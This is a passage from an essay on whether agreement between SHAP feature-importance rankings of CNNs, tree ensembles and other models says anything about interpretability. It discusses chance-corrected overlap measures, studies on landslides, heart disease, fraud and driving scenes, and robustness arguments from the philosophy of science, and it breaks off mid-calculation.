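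*Comparative Explainable AI for Breast Cancer Classification* (2026) reports the opposite pattern when comparing a boosted ensemble with a logistic regression on 30 features. Spearman's correlation between the two feature rankings is only 0.578, yet the models share seven of their top ten features. The paper treats this overlap as evidence that the shared features carry a predictive signal "beyond what any single model's architecture alone would produce".

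The freight models look more alike than the cancer models if a researcher reports only the correlation, but reporting only the top features could easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two lists of k features, drawn at random from the same d features, share k²/d features on average. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that they share exactly r:

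$$P(r)=\frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{d-k}{k-r}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

Two random top-five lists drawn from the same 20 features share 25/20, or 1.25, features on average. They share three or more about 7.3% of the time, and four or more about 0.5% of the time.

When there are few features, even a perfect match can easily be due to chance. The pump models had the same top three out of five features, but two random rankings would have the same top three one time in ten. The seven shared features in the cancer study are much harder to attribute to chance, because random lists would share 3.3 on average and seven or more only about 0.5% of the time.

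Some measures build this correction in. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses the consistency index:

$$I_C=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Chance-corrected overlap averages zero for random lists and equals 1 for identical ones. If two lists of five features, chosen from the same 20, share three features, their plain overlap is 60% but their corrected score is 0.47. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists correction for chance among the properties that a measure of feature selection stability should have. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) calculated a range of measures for all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and the one measure without a chance correction behaved very differently from the rest.

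The number of features also affects comparisons between studies. *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (Benymon, 2026) compared a logistic regression and four tree ensembles, first on 19 columns of health survey data and then on 36, after adding information about exercise, alcohol, smoking and sleep. The Jaccard index expected by chance for the top ten features was 0.365 with 19 columns and 0.167 with 36, so the same raw index indicates less agreement beyond chance with 19 columns than with 36.

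Adding the lifestyle columns lowered the average Spearman correlation between the models from 0.873 to 0.806, mostly because the models had more unimportant columns to rank. Over the original 19 columns, the correlation was still 0.863. Benymon also shuffled the lifestyle values among the participants, which made them useless for prediction, and retrained the models. The correlation over all the columns fell further, to 0.776, but over the original 19 it was again 0.863.

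### Why random order is too weak a baseline

The calculations so far assume that every ranking is equally likely. This is unrealistic if some features are plainly noise, because any competent model will rank those near the bottom. Two models' rankings can then overlap more than the chance baseline even if they have nothing else in common.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 features are noise and both models rank them last, but each model orders the 10 useful features at random. The top-five lists now come from 10 candidates instead of 20, so the expected overlap doubles to 2.5 features.

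| Features shared by two top-five lists | All 20 features in random order | 10 noise features always last |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 36.6% | 89.7% |
| At least 3 | 7.3% | 50.0% |
| At least 4 | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| All 5 | 0.006% | 0.4% |

Spearman's correlation is affected even more. In this example it averages 0.75, although the models agree only on which features are useless. If they agreed perfectly on the order of the useful features and the noise features stayed in random order, the average would rise only to 0.88. Going from no agreement to perfect agreement on the useful features therefore adds only 0.13, which helps explain how the freight models could have such high correlations and such different top fives.

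A stricter baseline is a ranking made without a model. The researcher sorts the features by the absolute value of their correlation with the label in the training data, then checks whether the CNN and the tree ensemble overlap more with each other than each does with this list. If they don't, their agreement may show only that both detected what a researcher could find by checking one feature at a time. Features that both models rank highly but the list ranks low are more interesting, since the models may have detected a curved relationship or a combination of features.

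Simply listing the top features from each method can be a good way to show overlap. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, compared importance scores from a random forest and a logistic regression with statistics that involve no trained model. The top features were highly consistent. The same feature ranked first in both models and on two of the statistics, and third on another, mutual information.

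The stricter baseline is especially important when researchers have already filtered the features. *Explainable machine learning with wavelet‐enhanced multi‐scale texture analysis*, an ultrasound study of diabetes, extracted 224 features from each image and kept only those that differed significantly between patients and healthy people. Six of these recurred among the most important features in several of the seven classifiers. All the classifiers chose from features that had passed the same test, so a chance calculation with d = 224 would make the recurrence look far more surprising than it is.

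A baseline gives the low end of the scale for overlap, and retraining the same model gives a rough idea of the high end. Balfaqih and Arief retrained each freight model on 20 different splits of the data and compared its rankings across the runs. The average Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree ensembles, but only 0.38 for one of the small neural networks. If a network's top five changes this much with retraining, we can learn little from a single comparison with a tree ensemble, whether or not the lists match.

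Near-duplicate features make this worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on 50 boosted ensembles trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Two features in that data, worst perimeter and worst area, both measure nucleus size and have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the SHAP ranking flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A rank correlation counts each flip as disagreement, even though it hardly matters which of the two features a model uses.

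### The heart study

*Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* compared two boosted models, XGBoost and CatBoost, that used 13 features to predict which of 375 heart-attack patients had extensive coronary artery disease. The models' SHAP rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.978 and share four of their top five features, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.667.

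These figures are consistent with each other. With 13 features and no ties, a correlation of 0.978 means that the squared rank differences add up to 8, as they would after four separate swaps between neighbouring features. A single swap between fifth and sixth place would reduce the top-five overlap to four. Random lists would share at least four of their top five features about 3% of the time, and would reach a correlation as high as 0.978 far less often, so the random baseline is easy to reject.

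The stricter baseline, which ranks the 13 features without a model, gives a more mixed result. It sorts them by the standardized mean difference reported in the study, which is the gap between the average values for patients with and without extensive disease, relative to the spread of the values. The top feature is the ratio of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to LVEF, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Both models also rank this feature first, so their agreement about it adds little to what the group averages already show.

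After the ratio, the most influential features in the models were troponin T (a marker of heart muscle damage), glucose, kidney function and the size of the left ventricle. Kidney function and ventricle size were also in the top five of the simple ranking, but glucose was seventh and troponin T eighth. Troponin T levels did not differ significantly between the two groups of patients (p = 0.897).

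An obvious difference between the groups therefore doesn't explain why the models agree about troponin T. It may help both models predict disease in combination with other measurements, or both may have fitted noise in a small dataset. The tree models' accuracy doesn't suggest that they learned anything valuable. XGBoost would rank a random patient with extensive disease above a random patient without it 75.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for logistic regression.

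The researchers warn against causal readings and against taking the ratio's first place as proof that it predicts better than NT-proBNP alone, which was not among the 13 features. In a direct test on a related outcome, the ratio and NT-proBNP alone performed almost identically.

The larger problem with using this result in an argument about CNNs is that XGBoost and CatBoost are both boosted tree ensembles, so we should expect them to agree. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) reports SHAP rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.83 between two boosted models in two settings. In the same settings, the correlations between a neural network and either boosted model were only 0.18 to 0.24.

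### Agreement overall and agreement on single cases

The heart study compared only global rankings. Two models can have identical global rankings and still disagree about every case. The table below gives absolute SHAP values for two pumps.

| | Model A: vibration | Model A: temperature | Model B: vibration | Model B: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pump 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
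| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These global rankings get a perfect score on every measure of overlap. But an engineer who asks why pump 1 is at risk will get "vibration" as one model's explanation and "temperature" as the other's, and the explanations are swapped for pump 2.

Real models can also rank features differently in individual cases. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations across 20 datasets, using only cases where two models made the same prediction. The models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of these comparisons and had none in common in 8.0%. On a dataset about income, a boosted ensemble and a logistic regression had different top threes for 99.5% of the 200 people for whom they made the same prediction. Requiring all three features to match is a strict test, but a global ranking would not reveal any of these differences.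 *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports average correlations above 0.91 between the global rankings of its own method and those of three SHAP methods, but warns that these correlations do not establish that the explanations of single cases are equivalent.

Global rankings also omit the sign of each score. Suppose two temperature sensors on a pump always give the same reading. Model A doubles the first reading and subtracts the second, while Model B adds two thirds of the first to one third of the second. The models always give the same output, and both rank the first sensor higher. But when the sensors read 3 degrees above average, their interventional SHAP values are +6 and −3 in Model A and +2 and +1 in Model B, so a high reading on the second sensor lowers Model A's output and raises Model B's.

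Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 19 said that two explanations disagree if they give a top feature opposite signs. The researchers therefore defined stricter versions of top-k overlap. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both explanations, and signed rank agreement also requires the same rank. For KernelSHAP and LIME on the photograph CNN, top-k overlap was 0.95 and signed rank agreement was 0.82.

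Losing the direction of a feature's effect may be more serious than losing detail about its importance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test on 100 sentences in which researchers switched off features inside a language model and compared the effects with SHAP scores. Scores for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effects better than global scores did. They also seemed to predict the size better, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers considered only features active in the sentence.

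A researcher who has computed a global ranking already has the signed scores needed to calculate sign agreement for each case, so reporting how that agreement varies takes little extra work.

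## What comparisons of neural networks and tree models have found

Few published studies rank the same features for a CNN and a tree ensemble and report how closely the rankings match. More studies compare tree ensembles with other kinds of neural network, but their findings apply here only if CNNs behave similarly. In much of this work, the two models agree on one or two dominant features and rank the rest differently.

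### Landslides in the Three Gorges

Chen and Fan (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Interpretability of Statistical, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Models for Landslide Susceptibility*. They built eight kinds of model to predict where slopes fail in the Three Gorges Reservoir Area in China. Their data covered 10,819 recorded landslides and 11,000 landslide-free points at least three kilometres from the nearest landslide, with 19 factors for each location, such as elevation, slope, rock type, rainfall and distance to a road. The convolutional network slid its filters along this list.

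With all 19 factors, the CNN had an accuracy of 0.8447 and XGBoost 0.8420. SHAP ranked elevation and slope high in every model it was applied to, but the order of the other factors varied. Chen and Fan then used landslide survey reports and engineering knowledge to select nine factors that act directly on a slope, and dropped the rest. The CNN's accuracy fell to 0.8048 and XGBoost's to 0.8177, but the rankings became more alike. Slope and two measures of rainfall were now important across the models, although the importance of roads and vegetation still varied.

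Chen and Fan make a reasonable case that using the smaller set of factors improves interpretability at some loss of accuracy. A model with 19 factors can rely on some that correlate with landslides without affecting them. In their data, higher ground had fewer landslides, and a planner who assumed that height itself protects against them could make a bad decision. If every factor has a known physical role, the top-ranked one will at least make sense to a geologist. With the smaller set, the top factors for one well-studied landslide also matched the field report more closely.

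However, the rankings could have become more alike just because there were fewer factors to choose from. Two random top-five lists share 1.3 factors on average when there are 19 to choose from, and 2.8 when there are nine, in which case they must share at least one. Chen and Fan also judged consistency by looking at plots and didn't calculate overlap or correlation, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement is due to chance.

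The ten removed factors also included several that nearly duplicated others. Chen and Fan report a variance inflation factor of 8.98 for landform, meaning the other factors together account for about 89% of its variation. Elevation and ruggedness had values of about 7. Models can divide importance among such factors in many ways, so dropping them should make rankings more alike even if the factors are chosen without expertise. Repeating the comparison on random sets of nine factors would have tested this.

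The cut also reduced the CNN's accuracy more than XGBoost's, by 4.0 percentage points compared with 2.4. *Selection of contributing factors for predicting landslide susceptibility* (Chen and Fan, 2023), an earlier study of Kerala, India, found a similar difference. Keeping the more important factors improved the accuracy of the conventional machine-learning models, but two common methods for choosing them made the deep models worse.

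The 2024 paper gives exact lists of the top three factors by SHAP for one site, the Wushanping landslide, from the models that use nine factors. An LSTM is a recurrent network, and a support vector machine is an older method that separates two classes with a boundary.

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Slope | Peak rainfall | Distance to road |
| LSTM | Slope | Distance to fault | Average rainfall |
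| XGBoost | Slope | Rock type | Vegetation |
| Support vector machine | Slope | Peak rainfall | Wetness index |
| Logistic regression | Slope | Average rainfall | Rock type |

All five models rank slope first. Five random rankings of nine factors would put the same factor first about once in 6,600 attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The CNN and XGBoost have no other factor in common in their top three. Across all ten pairs of models, the second and third places have 0.3 factors in common on average, while random choices from the remaining eight factors would give 0.5. Counting the two rainfall measures as one factor raises the average to 0.7, against about 0.6 by chance. The rankings therefore agree on slope at this site, but there is no sign that they agree on any other factor.

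The CNN's ranking also depended on the explanation method. Chen and Fan also explained the CNN with DeepLIFT, the technique on which DeepSHAP is based. With nine factors, DeepLIFT ranked rock type and rainfall highest, whereas SHAP ranked slope and rainfall highest. Chen and Fan give the general Shapley formula but do not name the SHAP explainer or the background data they used for each model, so some of the differences between the CNN and XGBoost may come from the SHAP settings.

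### Simulated data, dementia and handwritten digits

Lin and Fukuyama compared a single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network on three tasks and found that agreement decreased from each task to the next.

The first task used 1,500 simulated cases with ten features and three classes. Two features largely determined the class, partly through their product, and the other eight had small random weights. All three models ranked the two strong features highest. XGBoost was 94% accurate and the network 96%.

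The models agreed on more than the feature ranking. Cases belonged to the third class if the first feature was positive and the second negative, or the reverse, and the SHAP values of all three models separated these two groups. So models that work very differently can produce matching explanations, at least when two features dominate and the data contain no near-copies of them.

The second task was to classify people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, using 39 features. All three models gave the most importance to a score from the Clinical Dementia Rating, an interview about memory, problem-solving and other abilities, but they differed on the features that came next. Agreement on the top feature is not surprising, because a score for the severity of dementia measures much the same thing as the diagnosis. A researcher could have found that feature by checking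 each one separately.

The differences lower in the rankings are also hard to interpret. XGBoost can handle missing values, so Lin and Fukuyama used data from all 2,422 patients for it. The network needed complete records, which only 737 patients had. Patients who complete every test may well differ from those who don't, so the differences in ranking may come from the patients as well as from the models.

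Only the third task, recognising handwritten digits, involved a CNN. Lin and Fukuyama trained the models on 20,000 images of 784 pixels each and tested them on another 5,000. The CNN was 98% accurate and XGBoost 96%, but Lin and Fukuyama found no agreement between the two models on which pixels mattered most. Both models spread importance thinly over many pixels.

Single pixels are poor units for explaining a CNN. Its sliding filters can detect a vertical stroke anywhere in an image, but SHAP assigns importance to the specific pixels the stroke covers. If the stroke is slightly further left in another image of the same digit, SHAP assigns importance to different pixels.

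Suppose an image is a single row of 12 pixels, with a three-pixel stroke that is equally likely to start at any of the first ten positions. In each image, the three pixels under the stroke get a SHAP value of 0.3 and the others get zero. The stroke covers each of the middle eight pixels in three of its ten positions, so these pixels tie for first place with a mean absolute value of 0.09. It covers each end pixel in only one position, for a mean of 0.03. The global ranking shows where strokes tend to fall, but it does not show that the network was detecting a stroke.

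XGBoost compares the brightness of individual pixels with thresholds. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so it may matter little which of them a tree uses. When Lin and Fukuyama plotted the two models' SHAP values, XGBoost's values formed groups that corresponded to the digits. The CNN's values formed clear groups for only four digits, although the CNN was more accurate.

Lin and Fukuyama attribute this mismatch to the shifting strokes. The explanation method may also have contributed. They describe KernelSHAP as the most popular choice for neural networks, and if they used it here, sampling error could easily have reordered hundreds of pixels with nearly equal scores. The CNN and XGBoost probably do recognise digits differently, but in either case the mismatch in pixel rankings is weak evidence of that.

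### Twenty-four datasets with matching predictions

Models may have different explanations because they make different predictions, so *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, from March 2026, compares only cases where the models give the same yes-or-no answer.

The main experiment used four types of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. The datasets had between 4 and 856 features. On average, all five models gave the same answer in 68% of the test cases. For each of these cases, the study calculated the Spearman correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models, which produced 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

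A further experiment added neural networks. The paper treats a correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement.

| Pair of models | Mean Spearman correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

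The paper concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. The figures fit this conclusion well for trees and linear models, but less well for networks, because two networks agree with each other only slightly more than a network agrees with a tree ensemble. The paper acknowledges that this complicates its account and suggests that networks reach different solutions depending on their random starting weights.

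A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If repeated measurements are noisy, the correlation between them cannot reach 1 even if they measure the same thing. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the correlations within each group:

$$\frac{0.509}{\sqrt{0.717\times 0.552}}\approx 0.81$$

By this estimate, more than half of the gap between 0.509 and perfect agreement comes from variation among models of the same type. The estimate is rough, because the tree pairs include different kinds of ensemble and the correction assumes random errors, but it suggests that comparing one network with one tree ensemble can make the two types look much less alike than they are.

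The top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons in the main experiment, which included no neural networks. They differed in 87.6% of comparisons between a tree ensemble and a logistic regression.

Several details limit what the study can show about CNNs. Its networks are multi-layer perceptrons, which have no convolutional filters. It counts two predictions as the same if the models give the same answer, even if one puts the probability at 51% and the other at 99%. The definitions and published code indicate that the correlations use signed SHAP values for single cases. A feature that strongly lowers the output therefore ranks last, while a global ranking by mean absolute SHAP value would put it near the top.

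The study also used different explainers for different models. It used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for logistic regression, and it does not specify the explainer for the networks. It repeated part of the comparison with LIME, which works the same way on every model. On the five datasets in that check, tree ensembles still agreed more with each other than with logistic regression, but the gap was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main experiment. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, but using the same explainer for every model could also have reduced it.

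The paper presents another experiment as its central result. Pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had SHAP values with a correlation of exactly 1.000. For XGBoost and logistic regression models trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.369. The paper concludes that randomness in training explains none of the difference between model types.

But the models used XGBoost's default settings, which build each tree from every row and column. Changing the seed therefore changes little or nothing, so the experiment probably compared identical copies of one model. Ensembles that actually differ do not rank features identically. Among the 50 XGBoost models in *The Attribution Impossibility*, four pairs of closely related features swapped places between 28% and 48% of the time.

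The paper also states a theorem about interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. According to the theorem, if the true relationship contains an interaction, tree ensembles will always agree more with each other than with linear models, however much data there is. A linear model cannot represent the interaction, and its SHAP values reflect this.

The theorem does not apply when two types of model can approximate the same functions. A remark in the paper extends the result to neural networks, but this exception may well cover a network and a tree ensemble, because each, if large enough, can approximate almost any function of a table's columns, including interactions. If it does, the theorem gives no reason to expect a permanent difference between a CNN and a tree ensemble. Lin and Fukuyama's simulated data contained a strong interaction, and XGBoost and the network still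 ranked the same two features highest.

The exemption also does not guarantee agreement, because the proof uses the conditional value function. With the interventional value function, two models can give identical outputs on all the data and still have completely different scores, as the duplicated-columns example showed.

In an appendix, the paper reports a small test on handwritten digits, in which 32.2% of pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5. The higher correlations among the remaining pairs seem to conflict with Lin and Fukuyama, who found no agreement among the most important pixels. Both findings could be right, because pixels near the edge are blank in almost every image. Models that ignore the same blank pixels can have a fairly high rank correlation without sharing any of their top pixels.

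### How much equally good models of one type differ

Researchers call the models that perform about equally well on a task its Rashomon set. If these models rank features differently, the result of comparing one CNN with one tree ensemble depends partly on which two the researcher happened to train.

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Rashomon in the Streets* for models that analyse driving scenes. The models predict what a car will do, such as steer left slowly, from the positions and movements of the objects around it. The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models and included them all because each performed well enough. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them, and kept the 32 best.

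They then ranked the features for each scene and calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among many rankings. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common:

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of features, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank across all the models and the average of these totals. W was 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the networks. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of models is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is about 0.31 for the boosted trees and 0.04 for the networks. Two equally good networks therefore ranked the features almost independently.

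Agreement was higher among models that correctly identified the object causing the car's action, with a W of 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. Part of this increase may be an artefact of excluding the incorrect models, because W tends to be larger when fewer models are compared. Unrelated rankings from m models have an expected W of 1/m. The highest value for the networks was 1.00, which Spieker and colleagues interpret as perfect agreement in some scenes, but a scene with only one correct network would also have a W of 1.

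The study also uses Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement on which features belong in the top k. For the boosted trees' most influential features, kappa was between 0.6 and 0.9, which the researchers find reassuring. However, they appear to set the agreement expected by chance at one half for every k. With 42 features, random rankings would then score about 0.91 for k = 1, 0.58 for k = 5 and almost zero for k = 20. High kappa is therefore weak evidence of agreement when k is small, but better evidence when k is large, where the trees scored higher than the networks.

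The results cover only agreement within each type of model, although the abstract mentions agreement between the two types. A direct comparison would have been difficult because the boosted trees received 42 features describing one pair of objects at a time, while the networks received 45 features and the whole scene.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined the sources of variation among networks. Training has several random elements: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units to prevent overfitting. The researchers varied one element at a time and trained 100 networks for each setting. They used multi-layer perceptrons for three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a CNN, for two image datasets.

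Researchers compared the top features of networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between top features more than changing the order of examples or the dropout did. For the CNN, it mattered less which of these they changed. The pattern was similar across four attribution methods, none of which was SHAP.

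Two random lists that each contain 10% of the features share 10% of their entries on average, however many features there are. Longer lists only bring the overlap closer to that average. List length therefore doesn't support Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that accidental overlap may be more likely for the images, where the top 10% contains about 307 values in one dataset, than for the tables, where it contains only a handful. They also warn that they used different data for the two architectures, so the comparison can't show that CNNs are more stable than perceptrons.

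This study did not include tree ensembles. The freight study by Balfaqih and Arief included tree ensembles and a small neural network. As in the driving study, the tree ensembles' top features were more stable than the network's.

### Fraud, medicine and network security

Other recent studies report very different correlations between networks and tree ensembles. Much of the variation comes from which features they include.

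| Study | Networks | What the rankings cover | Correlation with tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balfaqih and Arief | Three neural networks | All 47 features | 0.83 to 0.98 (range for all pairs of models) |
| *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* | Multi-layer perceptrons | Features in single cases | 0.509 on average |
| *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* | One neural network | Mean absolute SHAP values in four settings | 0.18 to 0.36 |
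| *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) | LSTM and transformer | Features in the top 30 of at least one model | −0.145 and −0.197 |

Unimportant features inflate the freight correlations, whereas the fraud study's feature selection lowers its correlations. The study started with 405 features but kept only those that ranked in the top 30 for XGBoost, the LSTM or the transformer, a network that weighs different parts of its input against each other. This removes the features that rank low in all three models and keeps those that rank high in one and low in another, which pulls the correlation down. Even unrelated rankings would tend to correlate negatively after this selection, so the negative correlations do not show that the models rank features in opposite orders. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

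The fraud study also used McNemar's test to check whether the LSTM and XGBoost make the same mistakes. It found no significant difference (p = 0.984) and concluded that their errors are almost identical. But the result shows only that their error rates are similar, because McNemar's test compares the number of cases that one model alone gets wrong with the number that the other alone gets wrong. Two models that each made 50 mistakes on entirely different cases would also show no difference. The test therefore leaves open whether the LSTM and XGBoost make the same errors, which would make them an example of models that behave alike but have unrelated explanations.

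Whether two models appear to agree can depend on whether their features are compared by exact name or by broad group. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (2026) compared XGBoost with TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, in two target settings. Within each setting, the two models' top ten features had little or no exact overlap. Across all four lists, 33 of the 40 entries were different features. Yet in both kinds of model, the features came from the same broad groups, including prescriptions, psychiatric diagnoses and age.

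Tree ensembles can agree with each other much more closely. In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, two boosted ensembles and a random forest had the same top three features out of 30. They agreed less on lower-ranked features. The texture of the worst cell nuclei ranked fourth and sixth in the boosted models and twelfth in the forest, and average smoothness ranked ninth, tenth and twentieth.

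Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, trained a CNN and an LSTM, but no tree ensemble, to detect attacks from 41 features of network traffic. Both models were 99% accurate. For denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests, three features were influential in both models: `srv_serror_rate`, `dst_host_srv_serror_rate` and `serror_rate`. All three measure how often connections fail, so this may be closer to one shared finding than three. The LSTM relied most on whether the user had logged in, which was not the CNN's top feature.

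Ayan and colleagues also used a different explanation method for each model. They used KernelSHAP for the LSTM and DeepSHAP for the CNN, with GradientSHAP as the CNN fallback when software versions were incompatible. They report errors in the dimensions of the SHAP output from both CNN methods. They explained 100 test cases for each model. Adding a boosted ensemble and running KernelSHAP on all three models would have directly compared a CNN with trees on features that both can use in the same form.

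## Why different models can produce the same ranking

Chance cannot explain all the agreement in these comparisons. For example, five models all ranked slope first for the Wushanping landslide. If they agreed only because they share data and methods, premise 2 fails.

### The argument from independent routes

The best reason to take agreement seriously is that independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of someone who steps on several scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. Any one scale might be faulty, but unrelated faults are very unlikely to produce the same wrong number, so it is rational to believe the reading.

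Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on a result. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out Wimsatt's arithmetic. If n methods each have a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that they all mislead us is pⁿ. For methods that each fail 20% of the time, this is 4% with two methods and 0.8% with three.

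*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) applied the idea to mathematical models, which always contain simplifications that biologists know to be false. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

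One of Levins's results was that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Two models with very different descriptions of the environment supported it. But both assumed that populations move towards an optimum, and neither included genetics. Levins therefore added a third model with an explicit gene, and the result still held.

A CNN and a tree ensemble seem to suit this argument well because they work so differently, and a match between their rankings makes it less likely that the ranking comes from a quirk of either architecture.

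Schupbach argues that the overall difference between two methods matters less than which rival explanation the new method can rule out. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jostling in water and suspected that the motion was peculiar to those large, cylindrical grains. He then repeated almost the same experiment and saw the motion in other pollens, which ruled out that explanation, and later in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter.

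By this standard, adding a tree ensemble rules out the rival explanation that the ranking comes from the CNN's architecture. The other rival explanations remain if the rest of the comparison stays the same.

### Errors that both routes share

According to Schupbach, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's requirement of a common assumption "guarantees that the models under consideration are not independent". Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) sets out the rest of their argument. If we know that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, the shared result could come from a shared error. But scientists mostly want to use the method when all their models are idealised.

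Levins had already described a case like this, in which two models of population growth both predicted smaller average populations for species with a high growth rate. But in both models, a high growth rate also made populations crash faster when they exceeded what the environment could support, which may not be true of real species. Adding a constant rate of loss to outside predators could reverse the result in the simpler model. If the environment supports 100 animals and predators remove 10% per unit of time, the population settles at 50 with a growth rate of 0.2 and at 80 with a growth rate of 0.5.

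Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that the method is meant to distinguish results that come from the models' common core from those that come from their simplifications. If a result holds under every plausible variation, it comes from the core. Whether it is true of the world then depends on whether the core is true.

A convolutional network and a tree ensemble trained on the same table of data differ in architecture. If they rank the features similarly, that is some evidence that other accurate models of the table would too, although two architectures are a small sample of the alternatives. Their agreement does not show that the table correctly represents the real pumps or patients it describes. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the general point that a result shared by different models can still be false because all the models contain the same false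 component.

Philosophers disagree about how much agreement between models can confirm. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the truth of a claim can't by itself explain why several models support it. The explanation must also include the fact that the models are adequate, "not by mere luck", for detecting whether the claim is true. Lehtinen is more optimistic, arguing in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that deriving a result without a suspect assumption should raise our confidence that the models' shared core produces it, but that this is evidence about the world only if the core or the result also has empirical support.

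Lehtinen answers a 2025 objection by McLoone, Orzack and Sober, who argue that defenders of the method treat logical truths as if they were evidence. The objection is weaker against feature rankings, because a ranking depends on real measurements as well as on logic. But if both rankings depend on the same measurements, the second adds little new evidence.

### What a CNN and a tree ensemble have in common

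*Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* defines robustness as support from several techniques with independent background assumptions. A typical comparison between a CNN and a tree ensemble barely meets this definition, because both models use the same training data, labels and features, and often the same explanation method.

Any bias in the data affects both models. Chen and Fan took their landslide-free points from places at least three kilometres from a recorded landslide. If ground that far away is flatter than stable ground near a landslide, every model trained on these points would overestimate the importance of slope. The agreement on slope could then come partly from how the researchers chose the points, although steep ground does slide more often.

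Labels can also make the rankings agree. Suppose the water company records a pump as failed whenever an engineer replaces it, and the engineers tend to replace pumps that vibrate. Vibration will then rank high in any accurate model because it predicts which pumps the engineers replace, even if many of those pumps would have run for years.

Feature engineering limits what the models can agree on. If the company never measured the age of the seals, neither model can rank it, and both may assign its importance to hours since service. If the researchers averaged vibration over a minute, both models lost information about short bursts. Giving the CNN the same prepared columns as the trees also makes the rankings less independent, though easier to compare.

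The explainer can also create agreement. In the earlier example with two identical columns, the conditional value function gave the same scores to two models that used different columns. The first two premises are therefore in tension, because both models need the same explanation method for their scores to be comparable, but any bias in that method then affects both rankings. Repeating the whole comparison with a second explainer for both models can reduce the problem.

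Even with perfect data and a perfect explainer, the two rankings should tend to agree because both models learn to reduce their errors on the same labels. With enough data and flexibility, the models should approach the same function, an idea that *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* uses in its proof about tree ensembles. SHAP scores depend on a model's outputs and the data, so if two models' outputs converge, their scores should too, even if the models work differently inside. This inference is safest for the conditional value function, because the interventional version also tests combinations of features on which accurate models may still disagree.

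This explanation holds even if the function is complex. Two models could both rank vibration first whether the rule they learned has three thresholds or three thousand.

### How much agreement should change our minds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these shared causes matter. Let I mean that the CNN's decisions are interpretable and A that the rankings agree. Bayes' rule gives the probability of I after we see A:

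$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid I)\,P(I)}{P(A\mid I)\,P(I)+P(A\mid \neg I)\,P(\neg I)}$$

Suppose we start with even odds that the decisions are interpretable, and expect the rankings to agree 80% of the time if they are. The odds after we see agreement then depend on how often we would expect it if the decisions are not interpretable.

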